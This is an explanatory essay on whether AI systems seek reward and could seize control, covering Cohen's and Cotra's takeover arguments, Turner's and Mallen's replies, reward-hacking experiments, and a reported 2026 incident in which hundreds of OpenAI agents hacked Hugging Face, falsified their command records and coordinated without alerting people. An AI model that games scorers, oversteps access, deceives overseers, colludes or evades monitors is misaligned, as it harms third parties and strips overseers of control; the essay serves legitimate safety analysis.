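By holding a card in front of the camera, the AI can test whether its reward depends on the number the box displays or the number the camera records. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the card shows 1. The reward is 1, so the AI rejects the hypothesis that reward depends on the box. Its best plan is now to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible. The box still measures the world with perfect accuracy, but the AI no longer has any reason to improve the world.

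Cohen argues that people would notice the card and switch the AI off, so an AI that plans far ahead would first make sure nobody could intervene. It would then keep using resources to protect the camera from ever smaller risks, such as a comet. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as a competition for energy that leaves people none for growing food. Cohen doubts that the argument extends to less capable AI, since tampering that people can see and stop is a poor way to earn reward in the long term.

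In the interview, he sets out six assumptions and describes cases in which most of them could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The AI forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow task that a fixed routine can do well |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that Cohen designed to violate this assumption |
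| It does not start out regarding the intended hypothesis as far more plausible than the one about the camera | A chess program, for which "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than any theory about computers |
| Experiments are cheap | An AI that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some way to take over | An AI sealed in a room with its operator |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | An AI not much more capable than the people resisting it |

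In Cohen's terms, critics who deny that trained models want reward mainly reject the assumption about the two hypotheses, because they expect a model to pursue the intended task without seriously considering that its reward might come from somewhere else. Cohen accepts this for chess, but he thinks it is less likely for an AI that has to discover what counts as success as it works, and whose task already requires it to understand cameras and computers.

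### Penalties for tampering

Seizing a data centre looks very different from ordinary work, so Magma might train Alex not to do such things. It could stage fake opportunities to tamper, then punish Alex for taking them. Cotra accepts that this would deter some fraud, theft and hacking, including some that Alex could have got away with. But as Alex learned more science, it would find security flaws no human knew about, and could infer that nobody had planted them. Christiano suggested to her that a model could also wait for an event too hard to fake in training, such as someone factoring an extremely large number.

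Magma could also go back and lower the scores for any tampering it discovered later. Cotra thinks Alex would respond by aiming for the score that remained after all corrections.

These replies assume that Alex treats each punishment as information about when people will catch it. Punishment might instead give Alex a lasting aversion to tampering. Children learn not to steal while they are too clumsy to get away with it, and most adults do not look for safe opportunities to steal. Cotra doubts that such an aversion would survive many rewards for deception. She also points out that Alex would have read about reward before reinforcement learning began, so it would not start out as naive as a child. Still, she says that better arguments that models carry over habits rather than goals could change her mind.

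In the appendices on Cold Takes, she also describes experiments that would change her mind. Researchers might take a model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Many successful predictions of this kind would show that people can foresee how training will fail to produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. Without them, she thinks it unwise to count on training failing in a way that happens to be safe.

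Magma might also use other AIs as guards. Cohen objects in the Hear This Idea interview that a guard trained the same way would want control of its own reward. A more capable AI could offer to secure the highest possible reward for both of them if the guard kept quiet. This would work only if the guard wanted long-term reward and believed the offer.

### Short episodes

Reinforcement learning often divides training into episodes, and Cotra defines Alex's reward as the total up to the end of the current episode. If an episode lasted an hour, Alex would have to seize control within that hour to benefit. Its probability of success would be close to zero, so the inequality would favour obedience.

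Cohen agrees that an AI that cares only about the next hour's reward would be unlikely to attempt a takeover. He warns that it might be able to stop the clock that ends the episode, so safety would depend on how long it needed to do that. He also proposes sealing the AI in a room with the person who rewards it and ending the episode before the door opens. The AI might manipulate that person, but it would gain nothing from causing events outside afterwards. It could still learn from all its earlier episodes. The disadvantage is that the AI could contribute only what that person was able to understand.

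Cotra concedes in a footnote that shorter episodes may reduce the risk. But Magma wants an AI that can notice an odd result, run experiments and write the paper, which could take millions of steps. A company racing forward would have a strong reason to reward the AI for the whole project.

The objection considerably weakens the idea that Alex would seize permanent control for the sake of reward, because reward that arrives after the episode doesn't count. It has less force against the idea that a model with other motives would do so, because short episodes limit what training rewards but don't guarantee that the model's own aims will end with the episode.

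### Better feedback

Better judges would leave Alex fewer mistakes to exploit. For example, Magma could have Alex talk to people who believe the Earth is flat while better-informed people rated its honesty. Cotra agrees that this would prevent some lies. But Magma would eventually run out of wiser judges, and Alex could always aim to please the wisest panel Magma could hire. Evaluators with many different biases would make Alex less certain whom it had to please, but flattery would still work on almost all of them.

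Magma could also require a justification for every answer. That would work well in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, but less well in economics or policy, where a persuasive argument may be wrong. Researchers have proposed having AIs debate each other so that people can judge small, simple claims. In the only systematic study of debate Cotra knew of in 2022, which used human debaters, dishonest debaters often had a way to win.

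With better feedback, training would still reward deception less often. The disagreement is over whether a few remaining opportunities to deceive are enough for training to produce a model that looks for them. Cotra thinks they are, because such a model would get slightly more reward than an honest one. She would expect training to produce the model that plays the training game even if both got the same reward, though she does not defend that view.

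Cohen's box shows that better judgement alone cannot prevent tampering, because even a perfect score has to reach the AI through equipment that the AI might alter. Cotra's suggestions go beyond better scoring to include stronger computer security around the reward, examining a model's internal workings, and rewarding honest procedures even when the results are worse. She argues that companies would probably have to take measures aimed specifically at preventing takeover, but she does not claim that preventing it is inherently very difficult.

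## Do AI systems pursue the measurements they are judged by?

The AI in Cotra's scenario seizes control of its reward because it wants reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this premise in 2022, arguing that reward changes what a system does but need not become something the system wants.

In the simplest kind of training that Turner had in mind, each attempt changes the network's internal numbers, its weights, as follows:

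change in weights = step size × reward × (direction that makes the action just taken more likely)

Reward is only a multiplier here, and the system doesn't need to observe it or have any concept of it. Turner's example is a robot that people reward for putting rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens routines for picking up rubbish. The robot may later work out that a button delivers the reward, but training has never strengthened a routine for seeking buttons. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and neglect the rubbish.

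The usual reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that aim for high reward. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. Suppose a coding model attempts 1,000 tasks. On 950 of them, only a working program passes the tests. The other 50 are too hard for the model, but it can pass their tests by writing the expected answers into the program.

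| The model's habit | Reward on 950 sound tasks | Reward on 50 flawed tasks | If it could edit its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task, and give up if stuck | 950 | 0 | Leaves it alone |
| Solve the task, and write in the answers if stuck | 950 | 50 | Leaves it alone |
| Do whatever raises the score | 950 | 50 | Edits it |

Training favours both cheating habits over the honest one, but it gives raising the score no advantage over writing in answers. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. He thinks almost none of the cheating that researchers had observed by 2025 was reward optimization in this sense.

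If Turner is right, Alex's training doesn't imply that Alex wants reward. Cotra's argument about models with other motives still holds, since those models would seize control for their own reasons. Christiano's concern about bad proxies also holds, because a model that writes in the answers already produces work that only looks good. Turner accepts that an ideal agent built to maximise reward would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like that agent.

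He has since given up part of the argument. In 2022 he assumed that a system would form other goals before it knew what reward was. But as Cotra noted, language models have already read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-focused thoughts from the start. He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to a forum, cites a stronger objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target.

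### Models that want to do well

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen's threat model covers AIs that want to do well under training and selection, not only those that want reward. He calls them fitness-seekers. One might want a high reward on its current task, another might want training to reinforce its latest action, and a third might want developers to deploy it. Mallen also includes models that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise well-meaning.

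He thinks fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in several ways. Their goals are often modest enough that people could satisfy them without giving up much. They are also selfish, so a model that cares only about reward on its current task would report another copy's misconduct if that earned it more reward. And people will probably notice them, because a model that cares only about the present task can't wait years for a safe moment to cheat. The exception is a model whose goal is to be the one developers deploy, which comes closest to a schemer because it has reason to look trustworthy and to hide other copies' misbehaviour.

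Mallen nevertheless describes four routes to disaster. In one, which he calls "Potemkin work", a fitness-seeker works hard only on what somebody might check. Safety research is harder to check than research that makes AI more capable, because people can run a new model and see whether it performs better. Companies that gave both kinds of research to such models might therefore get rapid progress in capability but safety plans that only looked sound.

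The models' motives might also change after release. A single copy that has to do an impossible task, or realises nobody is rewarding it any more, might adopt some larger ambition and pass it to other copies through shared notes. An ambition to gain influence would tend to spread more readily than a wish to do well on the current task, because a copy with that ambition would have a reason to recruit others.

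A model with modest wants is also easy to bribe. A hostile person or a more ambitious AI could promise it reward later in return for help now. Mallen speculates in a table note to *Fitness-Seekers*, an earlier Redwood Research post, that some models might help with a takeover without being asked, because they expect future AIs to reward those who contributed.

On the last route, the models seize control to make sure they achieve their goals. This is Cotra's mechanism. Mallen shares some of the scepticism about it, since taking over the world requires a lot of effort for a high score on one task. But he thinks a sufficiently powerful model might find force more reliable than trusting people, especially if it aimed for long-term success.

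People might reduce these risks by giving fitness-seekers most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. For example, developers could promise a high score in advance, so that the model gains little by cheating. This raises the reward for obedience in the previous section's inequality almost to the maximum. Mallen calls the idea speculative. It requires models to believe the promise, and it could make them less useful. He also doesn't expect it to work indefinitely as models become more capable.

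### Cheating in tests and training

AI systems often cheat knowingly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, catalogued cheating in its own evaluations using simple checks of the models' written reasoning. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concluded that the models knew users did not want them to cheat, but cheated anyway.

Cheating can badly distort a measurement, as METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The figure was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not regard the estimates as robust. Still, someone who missed the cheating would have credited the model with a horizon more than 23 times as long. We can't infer from the gap why the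 model cheated, because both of the cheating habits in the table would produce it.

An earlier experiment by the AI company Anthropic comes closer to testing whether models desire reward itself. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* describes how researchers trained models on increasingly serious ways of gaming a task, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts the low rate in his favour, though the few models that did rewrite the function had not been trained to.

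Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) suggests that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to other, worse behavior. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began cooperating with malicious users and feigning good intentions. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

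Preventing the cheating also prevented the other misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A model that cheats with permission is still following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. This result fits Turner's view that the reward alone doesn't determine which goals a system learns. The experiment also gives Cotra some support, because the system learned to undermine people who were checking its work. However, the researchers had taught the model the tricks, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would have the same result. Mallen considers inoculation prompting promising but worries that it could encourage scheming, since it teaches a model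 to protect its existing motives while doing whatever training rewards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and submit a hidden string of text as proof. The exercises' creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

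OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attackers got into private database records and code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not known the attack was under way. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical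 Report* describes as an internal research prototype, not intended for release.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how their automated scorer worked, because they were looking for ways to fool it or tamper with it. They already had the answers, since within hours of setting up their main message board they had worked out how to generate the correct string for any exercise. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. The attack looked at first like a theft of answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described it that way.

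Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or past attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI's scorer did not in fact read the records, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

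Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own commands. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, and all of the entries appeared to be small tests. In their reasoning, the agents talked about deceiving the scorer but rarely about deceiving people, who would have read the same records. None tried to alert a human. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

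The incident shows that AI systems will knowingly break into another company's computers in connection with a score, but not that they wanted lasting control of their reward. They were trying to pass particular exercises, and the investigators report no plan to keep control of the scoring afterwards. The incident is also not a clean test of Turner's claim. The agents did try to influence the scoring itself, which goes beyond writing in answers. But an agent with an impossible exercise never had to choose between finishing its task and getting a good score. The score may also never have served as a training reward, because this was an evaluation.

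The investigators could not determine why the agents behaved this way. OpenAI set the inquiry's scope, which excluded the behaviour's origins in training, and the investigators could not run the main model. They spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI assistance to read the records, mainly from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that relying on a model in this way would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. The investigators acknowledge that they can't rule out deception by their AI assistants.

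Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a more alarming interpretation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the attack, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and corrupt the company's monitoring, until they controlled the development of their successors. The July agents had shown they could organise on the necessary scale. Her forecast also requires agents that try to stay hidden from people for a long time, and she grants that the July agents were not trying very hard.

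### Whether the agents were selfish

These agents helped one another at some disadvantage to themselves, whereas Mallen expects fitness-seekers to be selfish. They shared discoveries freely and seldom left the work to others. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, to learn something useful to the group. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early but then agreed.

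Whether this contradicts Mallen depends on how the agents believed they would be scored. Suppose an agent can give up its own 2% chance of passing to raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. If each agent has its own score, the agent loses its 2% chance and gains nothing. If they share a score, the sacrifice is in the agent's own interest, because the group gains three expected passes and loses only 0.02.

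Wijk and colleagues do not report a shared score, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they thought their scores were separate. Several described their help as altruistic, and one wondered whether another agent's success would improve its own score, then decided to help regardless. But many of the agents that volunteered had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or had already seen the string and thought the scorer would disqualify them. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the cooperation may have carried over from that training.

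The incident is therefore some evidence against the prediction of selfishness, though weaker evidence than the talk of sacrifice suggests. It is stronger evidence against relying on selfishness for safety, because 700 agents joined the attack, whatever their reason for cooperating. Mallen himself warns that if developers train a model on the results of a whole deployment, it may treat everything its copies do as a single task, and something like that may explain the cooperation.

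### Pauses in training

OpenAI had an earlier warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system and used it to leave one another messages. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the vulnerability and replaced the system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following evening agents were communicating again. OpenAI's response resembles the safety effort in Cotra's story, in which a company corrects the misbehaviour it has found and carries on.

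The companies reacted more strongly to the attack itself. OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing all other training of its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a model planned for October.

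These pauses are evidence against the view that companies never slow down, but they don't contradict Cotra's assumption that companies would not stop before their models could defeat humanity. A company can pause several times and still reach that point. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it restarted the delayed run. The September pause is a better test of the assumption because OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

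Those safeguards may still be the obvious precautions Cotra had in mind. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes OpenAI as saying it had made its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. This should help if the next group of agents behaves like the last one. Mallen's analysis suggests that if OpenAI also trained its models against whatever the monitors caught, the models could become better at avoiding the monitors.
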